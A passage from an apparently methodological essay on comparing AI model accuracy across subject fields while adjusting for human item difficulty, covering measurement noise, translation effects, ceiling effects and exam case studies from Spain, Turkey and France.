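In the example, 110 items in each field have no partner. If B is the harder field, these are mostly A's easiest items and B's hardest. Dropping them limits the comparison to levels of difficulty found in both fields. Suppose 40 of the discarded B items are harder than anything in A, and the model fails 36 of them. Those failures matter to anyone who wants to use the model in B, but the adjusted gap leaves them out. A report of a matched comparison should therefore give the number of items discarded from each field, their difficulty, and the model's error rate on them.

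Sometimes the questions from two fields overlap too little in difficulty to be matched in pairs. *Error-free milestones in error prone measurements* (2009) used full matching to compare the earnings of men with and without a bachelor's degree, because the two groups differed too much in IQ, parents' education and size of home town for pair matching. Full matching can compare one member of a group with several members of the other. For example, one hard medical question might be compared with ten hard legal ones. This keeps more questions, but the result depends heavily on that medical question.

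### Why noisy scores leave a false gap

Difficulty scores based on a few people's answers are partly chance. A score's reliability, r, is the share of the variation within a field that reflects true differences in difficulty. An item with an unusually high score probably got there partly by chance, so its true difficulty is likely to be closer to the field's average. If μ is the mean difficulty of the field,

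expected true difficulty = μ + r × (observed score − μ)

Suppose the difficulty scores have a reliability of 0.6 in both fields, and mean difficulty is 0 logits in A and 1 in B. The researcher pairs two items that each have an observed difficulty of 0.5. The expected true difficulty is 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the A item and 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for the B item. The B item is therefore 0.4 logits harder on average, even though the scores match. If the model's log-odds of success fall by one logit for each logit of difficulty, a model that is equally good in both fields will appear 0.4 logits worse in B.

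At any score, the expected difference in true difficulty is (1 − r) × (μ_B − μ_A). A tighter tolerance doesn't reduce it, but more answers per item do. The table assumes that true difficulties have a standard deviation of one logit within each field, and that about 60% of people answer a typical item correctly without guessing:

| Answers per item | Reliability | False gap if the fields' means are 1 logit apart |
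|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.58 logits |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.41 logits |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.12 logits |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.01 logits |

If difficulty scores are more reliable in one field than in the other, matching on them can create a false gap even when the fields have the same mean. With both means at 0 and reliabilities of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, an observed score of 2 corresponds to an expected true difficulty of 1.8 in A but 1.0 in B. The model would look too good in B on items that score as hard and too weak on items that score as easy.

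Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found this bias in ImageNet-v2, a test for image classifiers. Another team had built ImageNet-v2 to replicate ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and had matched the two sets on the share of annotators who judged an image's label correct, using about ten annotators per image. Classifiers were still 11.7 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet-v2.

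The new photographs came from a pool in which a smaller share of raters, on average, agreed with the label, so a high share was more likely to be due to chance. In the original ratings, the average share was 73% for the new set and 71% for ImageNet. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh ratings per image, the averages were 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for ImageNet. Matching the images on the fresh ratings reduced the accuracy drop to 5.7 points, and a further correction for noise reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

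Ratings used to match the images can't also be used to check the match. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. The chosen coins look rigged on those tosses, and only other tosses show that they are fair. They found this bias in the original data when they repeated the matching with five ratings per image and held back the rest. The average share was 2 to 3 points higher in the five ratings than in the held-back ones. Researchers who match test items should likewise check the result with answers they didn't use for matching.

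Regression doesn't avoid the bias. If the model's log-odds of error rise by β per logit of true difficulty, noise flattens the estimated slope to r × β. The regression then removes only part of the difference between the fields' mean difficulties and assigns the rest to the field term:

estimated gap = true gap + β × (1 − r) × (μ_B − μ_A)

With a slope of 1 and the numbers above, the excess is again 0.4 logits. This formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates* (2019) notes that weighting on a value measured with error also leaves groups unbalanced on the true value, so reweighting to a common mix of difficulties has the same problem.

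### Correcting for the noise

Collecting more answers is the simplest remedy. If that costs too much, the researcher can use the formula for expected true difficulty to shrink each score towards its field's mean, then match items on the result. In the example, an A item with an observed score of 0.83 and a B item with an observed score of 0.17 both have an expected true difficulty of 0.5, so they make a fair pair.

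The researcher can estimate the reliability from the same data by splitting the people who answered each item into two random halves, scoring the items separately with each half, and correlating the two sets of scores within each field. If the correlation is c, the reliability of the full scores is 2c / (1 + c), so a correlation of 0.43 implies a reliability of 0.6. Pooling the fields would overstate the reliability, because the difference between their mean scores would raise the correlation.

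After shrinking, the fields usually overlap less than they did on raw scores, because noise spreads out the raw scores in each field. But shrinking can also increase overlap, as it did in the simulations in *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment* (Wasserman, Hansen and Elliott, 2025). The simulations matched schools on their estimated chance of joining a support programme, which depended partly on the average test scores of small groups of pupils. With raw scores, 21% of the schools in the programme had no match. Shrinking the scores lowered this to 5%, and a fuller statistical correction lowered it to 2%. Overlap increased because schools had joined the programme partly because of low raw scores, so noise in those scores had pushed them apart from the other schools.

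Something similar can happen if a benchmark's builders choose items by measured difficulty. If they keep only the items that few people answered correctly, some of those items will have got low scores by chance and will be easier than they look. The researcher should then shrink the scores towards the mean of the original pool, not the mean of the items the builders kept.

An errors-in-variables model handles the noise and the comparison together. It treats each item's true difficulty, b, as unknown and fits three relationships at once:

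- Within each field, true difficulties follow a normal distribution with its own mean and spread.
- Each person solves an item with log-odds of −b, so the number of right answers depends on b.
- The model's log-odds of error are α + β·b + γ·F, where F is 0 for field A and 1 for field B.

The fitted γ is the adjusted gap. An item's difficulty is hard to estimate from only a few answers, so for such items the fit relies more on the distribution for their field. Engstrom and colleagues used a similar approach with more flexible curves for their final estimate.

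Matching on two noisy scales, such as human accuracy and working time, doesn't necessarily help. Simulations in *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates* (Hong, Aaby and colleagues, 2017) showed less bias when the true values of the noisy measures were strongly correlated, but additional bias when their errors were correlated. Errors in accuracy and working time could easily be correlated if both measures came from the same few people.

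### The same question in two languages

The closest match is the same item in two versions. *The Masked Advantage* uses translated questions to test whether language models know more about a culture when asked in its own language. In its Rasch model, each item has one difficulty, b, in every language, while a model's ability, θ, can differ by language and type of question. The difference in the model's log-odds on the same item is therefore

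(θ_local − b) − (θ_English − b) = θ_local − θ_English

The study tested 79 models in English and 13 other languages. It took 2,058 questions that need no local knowledge from Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Questions about local culture came from regional benchmarks and ranged in number from 73 in Japanese to 1,000 each in Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English, and native speakers removed poor translations.

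The table gives average differences in ability, in logits, with positive numbers where models did better in the local language than in English:

| Languages | General questions | Cultural questions | Cultural minus general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

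Models did better in English on general questions, by 0.79 logits on average. On cultural questions, the English advantage was smaller or absent. The last column was positive for 98% of model-language pairs. *The Masked Advantage* concludes that models can usually access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their weaker command of that language often hides this advantage.

The study can show that the choice of language affects the general and cultural question sets differently, but not whether models are weaker on culture than on general subjects, because the two sets contain different questions.

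The direction of translation may explain part of that result. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes any question 0.2 logits harder, it lowers the local-language result on general questions and the English result on cultural questions by 0.2 each, which adds 0.4 to the last column. A penalty of nearly 0.4 logits would produce the entire average difference of about 0.75. The native speakers' checks make a penalty that large less likely, but the speakers rated the quality of the translations, not their difficulty.

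*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, from November 2026, examined whether translated items keep their difficulty. It tested 102 models on the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages (the MGSM benchmark), and 103 models on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. For each language, it used as anchors the quarter of the items with the most stable difficulty ranks, and checked the rest for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English.

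On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the MMLU items showed significant DIF. The average shift in difficulty, in either direction, was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and Spanish the lowest, at 21%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the shifts might be smaller for the strongest models, which probably handle languages such as Swahili better.

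These results contradict the assumption that each question is equally hard in every language, but they affect averages over many questions less, because the shifts in difficulty mostly cancel if they are random. With shifts as large as those on MMLU, the margin of error from these shifts would be about ±0.1 logits for 2,058 questions and ±0.4 for the 73 Japanese cultural questions. Comparisons of single questions or small sets are much less reliable.

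The study can't test for the uniform translation penalty that could bias *The Masked Advantage*, because a penalty shared by all items would shift the anchors too.

Translation also affects some subjects more than others. The share of MMLU items with DIF ranged from 23.5% in the humanities to 45.1% in STEM.

### Shared templates for different fields

Translating a question preserves its meaning and answer, but no similar process can turn a medical question into a legal one. A medical question is often hard because of the medical knowledge it requires, and a legal version would require different knowledge.

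The nearest substitute is a shared template, which keeps the solution steps and changes the subject matter. In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built 144 pairs of problems this way from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. In one pair, the solver must find the pressure of a gas for the physics problem and the pH of a weak acid for the chemistry problem. Both problems require recalling a formula, inserting the given values and calculating. But the gas formula needs only multiplication and division, while the acid formula also needs a square root and a logarithm.

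Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems. It and two other language models then rated whether the problems in each pair had matching logic, required different knowledge, were equally difficult, and contained all the necessary information. Two human experts rated a sample of the pairs, but the study didn't measure how many people could solve each problem.

The results by field are hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini solved 69.3% of the physics problems and 54.2% of the earth science problems, but every physics problem came from an existing benchmark, while Claude wrote every earth science problem to match a problem from another field. The gap could reflect this difference in origin as much as a weakness in earth science.

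A small change in a question's content can greatly change its difficulty. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, told people that a drink or dish was on a table and that someone had turned on the stove, then asked whether it would get warmer or colder. When the item was coffee, 79% correctly chose "colder", but less than 1% did when it was stew. The two questions share a template, but their difficulty for people differs by about six logits. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews a related effect in formal logic, where both people and language models tend to accept invalid arguments if the conclusion is believable.

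Templates can equalise the number of steps, question length, arithmetic and answer format, but not how widely known a fact is or how tempting a wrong answer looks. Another pair in *IsoSci* comes close to equal difficulty only because it needs almost no knowledge of either field. Both problems require calculating the probability that a sample average falls in a certain range, one for oxygen intake and the other for the concentration of a salt solution. These are statistics problems, so the pair reveals little about a model's ability in physics or chemistry.

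That pair also has a faulty answer key, which gives 0.6247 for both problems. This is correct for the oxygen intake problem, but the answer to the salt solution problem is about 0.878. A model that solved both correctly would get credit for the physics problem but not the chemistry one.

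## Whether questions hard for people are hard for models

Adjusting for human difficulty changes the gap between two fields only if models make more errors on the items that people find harder. In the regression described earlier, β is the increase in a model's log-odds of error for each logit of human difficulty. If people find field B's items one logit harder than field A's, the adjustment subtracts β logits from the gap. That is a full logit if β is 1, but if β is 0.1, the adjusted gap is almost the same as the raw gap.

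Most studies report a rank correlation instead of β. It is 1 if people and models put the items in the same order of difficulty, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Within a single field, studies that measured people's accuracy on each item mostly find correlations between 0.1 and 0.4.

### Tests with measured human difficulty

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. They gave 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, 4,183 items: 667 from the US Medical Licensing Examination, 793 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English, and 2,723 from the SAT, an American college admission test. They fitted a Rasch model to the answers to estimate how difficult each item was for models, then compared this with its difficulty for people.

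For the medical items, difficulty for people came from the answers of more than 300 medical students per item. The Cambridge questions had difficulty estimates from item response theory, and the SAT questions had only the labels easy, medium and hard.

| Test | Rank correlation | Items that over 90% of models solved | The same, for the third of items hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
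| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

At least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly on 70.4% of the hardest third of medical items, as ranked by student performance. The published figures imply that this share was about 78% for the other two thirds, so human difficulty made little difference. In Cambridge reading, the share was about 42% for the easier two thirds and 22% for the hardest third. Few items were easy for people but hard for models. Of the third of items that people found easiest in each test, no more than 1.3% were ones that most models got wrong.

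Like the percentile ranks described earlier, each "hardest third" is relative to its own test. One contains the items that medical students found hardest and the other those that learners of English found hardest, so the 70.4% and 22.1% don't show that models are better at medicine than at reading when the items are equally hard.

Säuberli and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is more detailed than marking its answer right or wrong. On Cambridge questions for intermediate learners, this probability correlated with the share of learners who answered correctly at between 0.32 and 0.56 across 18 models. On the American school questions discussed earlier, correlations were generally weaker and varied between subjects and grades. Most of the statistically significant ones were in reading and eighth-grade history. Some in fourth-grade history were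 negative, meaning that those models tended to give the correct option a higher probability on questions that pupils found harder. A few such results could be due to chance, because the study computed many correlations on small sets of questions.

A Polish specialist examination gives a clearer result within one field. Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, tested five models on 240 five-option questions in anaesthesiology and intensive care. The rank correlation between the share of examinees and the share of models that answered each question correctly was 0.36 in one exam session and 0.35 in the other. The models scored 66.3% on questions that fewer than half of the examinees got right and 87.4% on the rest, a difference of 1.26 logits.

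The odds of a correct answer were 3.5 times as high on the easier questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 5.0. That interval treats all 1,200 answers as independent, but the models tended to fail on the same questions. In the second session, ChatGPT 5.2 missed all eight questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed. Only 41 questions were in the harder group. If the five answers to a question carried no more information than one, the interval would be about 1.6 to 7.6. The relationship would still be clear, but it could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

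### Grade levels, lengths and ratings

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* estimated Rasch difficulties from the answers of thousands of models. It had no data on human accuracy, so it compared these difficulties with features that people often treat as signs of difficulty, such as school grade, question length, answer length, number of solution steps and expert ratings. Most correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of steps in the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. Neither pattern was consistent across benchmarks, as the number of steps correlated at −0.08 with difficulty in MATH, and answer length at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

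The paper concludes that different things make questions hard for people and for models, but its evidence is indirect. A grade level indicates when pupils meet a topic, not how many can answer a question about it. All the MATH problems also came from the hardest of that benchmark's five levels, and a narrow range of difficulty weakens any correlation.

One of the paper's example questions shows the problem with grade levels. MMLU-Pro labels it high-school level, but it is among the hardest tenth for models. It asks for the smallest sample that gives a poll a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The formula gives 1,536.6, so the answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also one of the ten options. Many pupils would probably choose 1,536 too, and a grade label can't show that.

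Expert labels may do better. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared easy, medium and hard labels on American school mathematics problems with pupils' results. In each grade, pupils did better on problems labelled easy than on those labelled hard. Labels like those on the SAT questions can therefore separate easier groups of items from harder ones, though they can't rank items within a group.

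For contest mathematics, Li and colleagues compared the *RIDE* study's Rasch difficulties, from 35 models and 2,000 questions, with ratings on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a website for mathematics competitors. The ratings reflect mainly how much reasoning a problem needs, and nobody measured how many people could solve these questions. The rank correlation between the difficulties and the ratings was 0.34. When the researchers averaged the models' accuracy at each rating level, accuracy tended to fall as ratings rose, with a correlation of −0.52. This larger correlation is weak evidence of a stronger relationship, because the published figures imply only ten levels, and a correlation of that size among ten points could easily be chance.

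*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) defines difficulty very differently. It combines 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short written answers to ten questions. A question counts as hard for people if human scorers often disagree about the grade, and as hard for a model if its grades differ from theirs. The estimated effect of human agreement on model agreement was 0.00 (95% interval −0.27 to 0.28). However, ten questions provide only ten values of human difficulty, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Scorers may also disagree because the marking guide is vague, even if the question is easy to answer.

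Hardy's analysis also adjusts the gap between fields, in a sense, by holding human agreement fixed. After this adjustment, models still agreed less with human scorers on reading questions than on science questions. Human agreement had almost no estimated effect, so the adjustment removed almost none of the gap.

### Why correlations can understate the relationship

A model that gets nearly everything right makes too few errors to reveal much about which items it finds hard. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. Suppose the human difficulty of a set of items has a standard deviation of one logit, and a model's log-odds of error rise by one logit for each logit of human difficulty. The correlation between human difficulty and the model's errors then depends on how many errors it makes:

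| Model's error rate | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 16% | 0.32 |
| 3% | 0.16 |

The slope, β, is 1 in every row, so adjusting for difficulty works equally well in all three cases. Even in the best case, the correlation is only 0.41, because whether a single answer is right or wrong depends partly on chance.

Ceiling effects probably explain much of the low correlation for the medical items. Even the weakest of the 21 models answered 71.2% of them correctly, and the strongest answered 96.6%. Hundreds of students answered each item, so inaccurate human data can't be the reason. A model can also predict, to some extent, which items students find hard. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to rate the difficulty of 201 of the same items, and its ratings correlated at 0.44 with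 the students' results.

Asking strong models to answer like weak students doesn't remove the ceiling effect. When Li, Chen and colleagues tried this, GPT-5's accuracy on SAT mathematics fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%.

A set of Dutch word puzzles shows the ceiling effect in real data. In *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors tested models on 200 puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, the clues for "advocaat" are a football coach, a drink and a profession. Three people attempted each puzzle. The table compares the 43 puzzles that none of them solved with the 57 that all three solved:

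| Model | Accuracy when no person was right | Accuracy when all three were right | Difference in points | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 95.3% | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 78.9% | 48 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 55.8% | 35 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 8.2% | 5 | 0.9 |

Human difficulty seems to matter only half as much for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-4.1 when measured in percentage points, but it matters equally for both in logits. Mistral 7B fails on nearly everything, so it has a floor effect rather than a ceiling effect. Its difference in logits is very uncertain, since 3.5% of 43 puzzles is only one or two.

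Both people and models also did better when the answer was a common word and when its Wikipedia pages had many views. The correlation between word frequency and accuracy was 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for people.

Correlations also fall when few people answer each item, because the measured human difficulty is then partly chance. If r is the reliability of the human scores,

observed correlation = true correlation × √r

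In the earlier matching example, three answers per item gave a reliability r of 0.42, so a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.32. The difficulty estimates for the Dutch puzzles also depend heavily on two people, who answered all 200, while seven others shared the third set of answers. A puzzle about an obscure football coach would look easy if those two people happened to know of the coach.

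Pooling weak and strong models can also lower a correlation. Suppose half of a test's items are easy for people and half are hard. Of 21 models, seven solve every item, seven guess among four options, and the other seven solve 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. The seven perfect models don't help distinguish hard items from easy ones, and the guessers add noise. The correlation between an item's human difficulty and the number of models that fail on it is then about 0.81. If all 21 models performed like the third group, it would be 0.96. The pool in Li, Chen and colleagues' study was similarly mixed, with scores on SAT mathematics from 23% to 95%.

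Pooling many models of similar strength raises the correlation, because chance differences between their answers cancel out. In this example, a single model from the third group would have a correlation of only about 0.61. A correlation from a study of one model therefore can't be compared directly with one from a study of 21, even if both used the same items.

### Errors that people and models don't share

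These statistical effects don't account for all of the disagreement. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and AI agents on 500 questions about collections of documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro each answered about 82% correctly, so neither was close to the ceiling. Only one of them was right on 107 questions, compared with roughly 145 if their errors had been unrelated, so their errors overlapped only a little more than chance would produce. When only the people were wrong, they had usually misunderstood something. The model's own errors came from not finding the right document about as often as from misunderstanding.

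Models can fail consistently on a question that most people find easy. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 29 of 30 attempts at a physics question that 87% of students get right. The question is easy on a human difficulty scale, so the failure adds to the model's adjusted gap in physics.

Such items make the adjusted gap less precise wherever they occur, but they bias it only if they are more common in one field than in the other. Questions with figures may have biased the gap in the Iranian entrance exams, where they were more common in electrical engineering.

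Human and model difficulty can also agree within each field but not between fields. A model may do worse on the questions people find harder in both mathematics and history, yet score much higher in mathematics than in history. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese exams by the average mark of human candidates and by the marks of several models. The rank correlation with the human marks was 0.04 for Qwen3.5-27B and between −0.14 and 0.22 for five closed models. The 2025 mathematics exam was the hardest for people, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. Adjusting for human difficulty would put that model's mathematics results even further ahead of its results in other subjects.

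With only 18 exams, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.50, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The average marks also depend on which candidates sat each exam.

### When slopes differ between fields

If a model's errors rise more steeply with human difficulty in one field than in another, the adjusted gap changes with difficulty and can even change sign. Suppose the model's log-odds of error at human difficulty d are:

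- field A: −2 + 1.0 × d
- field B: −1.4 + 0.4 × d

The adjusted gap is the second line minus the first, or 0.6 − 0.6d logits, so γ is 0.6 and δ is −0.6 in the earlier notation. The lines cross where the gap is zero, at d = −γ/δ = 1.

| Share of people who can solve the item | Difficulty | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Adjusted gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | −1 | 4.7% | 14.2% | +1.2 logits |
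| 27% | 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0 |
| 5% | 3 | 73.1% | 45.0% | −1.2 logits |

The model is weaker in B on items that most people can solve and stronger in B on items that few people can solve, so no single number describes the difference between the fields. With equal weight on the three levels of difficulty, the model's error rate is about 6 percentage points lower in B. With weights of 80%, 15% and 5% from easiest to hardest, it is about 6 points higher in B. Both calculations correctly hold difficulty fixed, but they support opposite conclusions about which field the model is weaker in.

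A regression without the interaction term would not show the crossing because it fits parallel lines. The estimated gap would then depend on the mix of easy and hard items in the dataset.

The slope relating model error to human difficulty could plausibly differ between fields. Human difficulty in a field of specialist facts may depend mostly on how few people have learned each fact, which should matter less for a model trained on most of the textbooks. Difficulty in mathematics may depend more on the length of the reasoning, and each extra step gives a model another chance to make a mistake. METR found that slopes for working time differ between kinds of task.

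The correlations in Li, Chen and colleagues' study can't show that the slopes differ, even though the one for SAT mathematics is three times the one for medicine. The medical items had the stronger ceiling effect, which lowers a correlation without changing the slope. The tests also measured human difficulty in different ways.

Noise in the human scores flattens a slope, so the two lines can also cross merely because fewer people answered each item in B than in A. Researchers should correct both slopes for the reliability of the scores before comparing them.

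Detecting a real difference in slopes takes many items. Suppose a model has an error rate of about 20% and the items' difficulties have a standard deviation of one logit. With 100 items per field, the 95% margin of error on the difference between slopes is about ±0.8, so a study of that size would probably miss the difference of 0.6 in the example above. With 1,000 items per field, the margin falls to about ±0.25. Studies that compare several fields at equal human difficulty, such as those of Spanish examinations and French trivia in the next section, should therefore report the gap between fields at several levels of difficulty, each with its own margin of error.

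## Whether gaps between fields remain at equal human difficulty

A few examinations and quizzes report each item's field, people's accuracy on it and the model's answer, which are the data needed to adjust for human difficulty. Most studies of these tests don't estimate an adjusted gap between fields, but their published totals often allow a rough estimate, which is the model's gap minus people's gap, both in logits. This estimate subtracts too much if human difficulty affects the model less than it affects people.

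### Spain's entry examinations

Spain selects trainees for specialties in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy through four parallel examinations with four-option questions. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the 839 valid items from January 2026 to 12 model configurations. These were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 4.5, each with a neutral and an expert prompt. For 828 items, the researchers had results from real candidates and answers from all 12 configurations:

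| Examination | Items | Candidates correct | Models correct | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 (0.17 to 0.42) |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 (0.26 to 0.49) |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 (0.26 to 0.49) |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.59) |

Candidates and models did best in medicine, then pharmacy, nursing and psychology. Within each examination, the correlations measure how similar item difficulty was for candidates and models. The correlation was lowest in medicine, which may be a ceiling effect because models made the fewest errors there. García-Hidalgo and colleagues don't treat the differences between these correlations as established.

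The largest raw gap, 6.1 points, is between medicine and psychology. Across all items, the models' accuracy rose by about 0.33 points for each point of candidates' accuracy. Candidates' accuracy was 12.5 points lower on psychology items than on medicine items, which accounts for about 4.1 points of the gap and leaves 1.9. The same calculation reduces nursing's gap with medicine from 3.0 points to 1.0, and pharmacy's from 1.3 to 0.6. Because the models' accuracy varied so much from item to item, each adjusted gap has a margin of error of about 3 points. All three could be zero, though psychology's could be nearly as large as its raw gap.

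A cruder adjustment, which only divides items into "traps" and non-traps, removes less of the gap. An item is a trap if candidates chose one of the wrong options more often than the right one. Models averaged 79.5% on the 147 traps and 96.2% on the other items. Psychology had 54 traps and medicine had 22, and this difference accounts for 2.5 points of the 6.1-point gap.

The candidates' results don't allow a strict comparison across professions, because each examination had different candidates. In logits, after correcting for guessing, the psychology gap falls from about 1.0 to 0.3. The true gap would be zero if psychology candidates were 0.3 logits more able in their subject than medical candidates are in theirs, and about 0.6 if they were 0.3 logits less able.

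The result also depends on how blank answers are counted. Candidates lose a point for each wrong answer, so some skip questions, and the percentages in the table leave out those blanks. Counting blanks as wrong lowers the candidates' average from 67.7% to 65.3% in medicine and from 61.7% to 55.9% in nursing. This widens the human difference between the two fields from 6.0 to 9.4 points, which at the same slope would remove the whole nursing gap.

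The psychology gap may even reverse when difficulty is measured by expert performance. Teaching staff agreed with the official answer key on 97.0% of medical items but only 88.1% of psychology items. This difference is larger than the one the models showed, so relative to these experts, the models look stronger in psychology than in medicine. But the staff disagreed with the key on only six medical items, too few to establish a reversal, and some disagreements may reflect doubtful answers in the key.

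Missing images inflated the gap between medicine and nursing. The researchers gave the models images for medicine but not for nursing or pharmacy. GPT-5.2 at high effort, with the neutral prompt, scored 99.5% in medicine and 90.5% on all 220 nursing items. Ten of the nursing items with images had no usable candidate results, and the model got at most one of them right. Without those ten, its nursing score is about 94.5%, and the gap falls from 9 points to 5.

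The models' scores were also close to perfect. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 items correctly, and GPT-5.2 at high effort missed only one medical item with the neutral prompt. Nearly a third of all errors came from the two Haiku configurations. Haiku scored 5 points lower in pharmacy than in medicine with the neutral prompt, but slightly higher in pharmacy with the expert prompt. Each configuration answered each item only once, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

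The ceiling explains only part of the disagreement between candidates and models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that were uniformly more able than people but for which the same items were hard. Even with the ceiling, the simulation gave a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.40 in the real data. It also predicted about 51 items that most candidates would get wrong and every configuration would get right, but the real data had 147. Human accuracy therefore misses much of what makes these items hard for models, and if what it misses differs between professions, that difference would appear in the adjusted gap.

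### French trivia

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 8,640 four-option French quiz questions. The questions cover 288 topics in 24 categories. Each topic has 30 questions, split about evenly between beginner, confirmed and expert levels. Every category therefore has nearly the same mix of labelled difficulty, so the raw gaps between categories are already adjusted for it.

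Large gaps remain on this measure. Models averaged 69% in history and 46% in music, a gap of 23 points with a margin of error of about 6. By comparison, their average over all categories fell by only 12 points from beginner to expert questions. But the labels may only rank questions within a topic, so an expert question about a singer could be harder for most people than an expert question about a war.

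Mosolova and Seddah had five French-speaking colleagues answer the questions on twelve topics. These were the six on which models did best, including world cities, Alan Turing and Microsoft, and the six on which they did worst, including French cheeses, the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard and the tennis player John McEnroe. Models did better than the colleagues on the first six topics and worse on the other six. Since the same people answered both sets, differences between the people tested can't explain the reversal.

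On the models' worst topics, people's accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' accuracy at every level stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores near 25% on beginner questions can't do much worse on expert ones, so models trail people most on the beginner questions. The adjusted gap therefore depends on the level of difficulty.

The flat line is partly a result of how the researchers chose the topics, though. They picked the topics with the lowest model averages, and if the average over three levels is close to 25%, no level can be far above 25% unless another is well below it. Some topics probably also had low averages by chance, so new questions on them would probably give a smaller gap. The human results are rough because only five people took part, and the study calls the comparison a pilot.

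The models seem to make errors largely because they don't know the facts. When Qwen3.5-9B could search the web, its accuracy on the whole French set rose from 47% to 79%. The age of the facts doesn't explain the gap between history and music. Models generally did worse on recent facts, but giving equal weight to each decade from the 1950s to the 2020s widens the gap from 23 points to about 35. History has few questions about those decades, so the larger figure is less certain.

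### Turkish examinations

Koçak, Oğuz and Akçalı avoided the problem of different examinees by using two sections of one examination. Koçak, Oğuz and Akçalı (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in medical education*, tested four models on the 2021 entrance examination for medical specialties in Turkey. It had 120 questions in basic medical sciences, such as anatomy and biochemistry, and 120 in clinical sciences. In the table, a positive gap means weaker results in basic sciences:

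| | Basic | Clinical | Raw gap (logits) | After subtracting the candidates' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 43.0% | 53.3% | 0.41 | |
| GPT-4 | 85.8% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2% | 79.2% | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3% | 77.5% | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| Command R+ | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 | −0.41 |

GPT-4 and the candidates both scored higher in the clinical section, and subtracting the candidates' gap between sections from GPT-4's removes most of it. Koçak and colleagues write that AI models in general did better in the clinical section, but the other three models scored almost the same in both. The adjustment creates a gap for these three because their scores barely changed in the section that people found easier. The margins of error are about 0.8 logits for GPT-4 and 0.5 to 0.6 for the others, so none of the adjusted gaps is clearly different from zero.

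The adjustment is probably too large for Command R+. GPT-4 got all 15 of the easiest questions right, and 71% of the hardest, which fewer than a fifth of candidates solved. Command R+ got only 5 of the 15 easiest right, and 43% of the hardest. Its errors have so little relation to human difficulty that its adjusted gap should stay close to zero.

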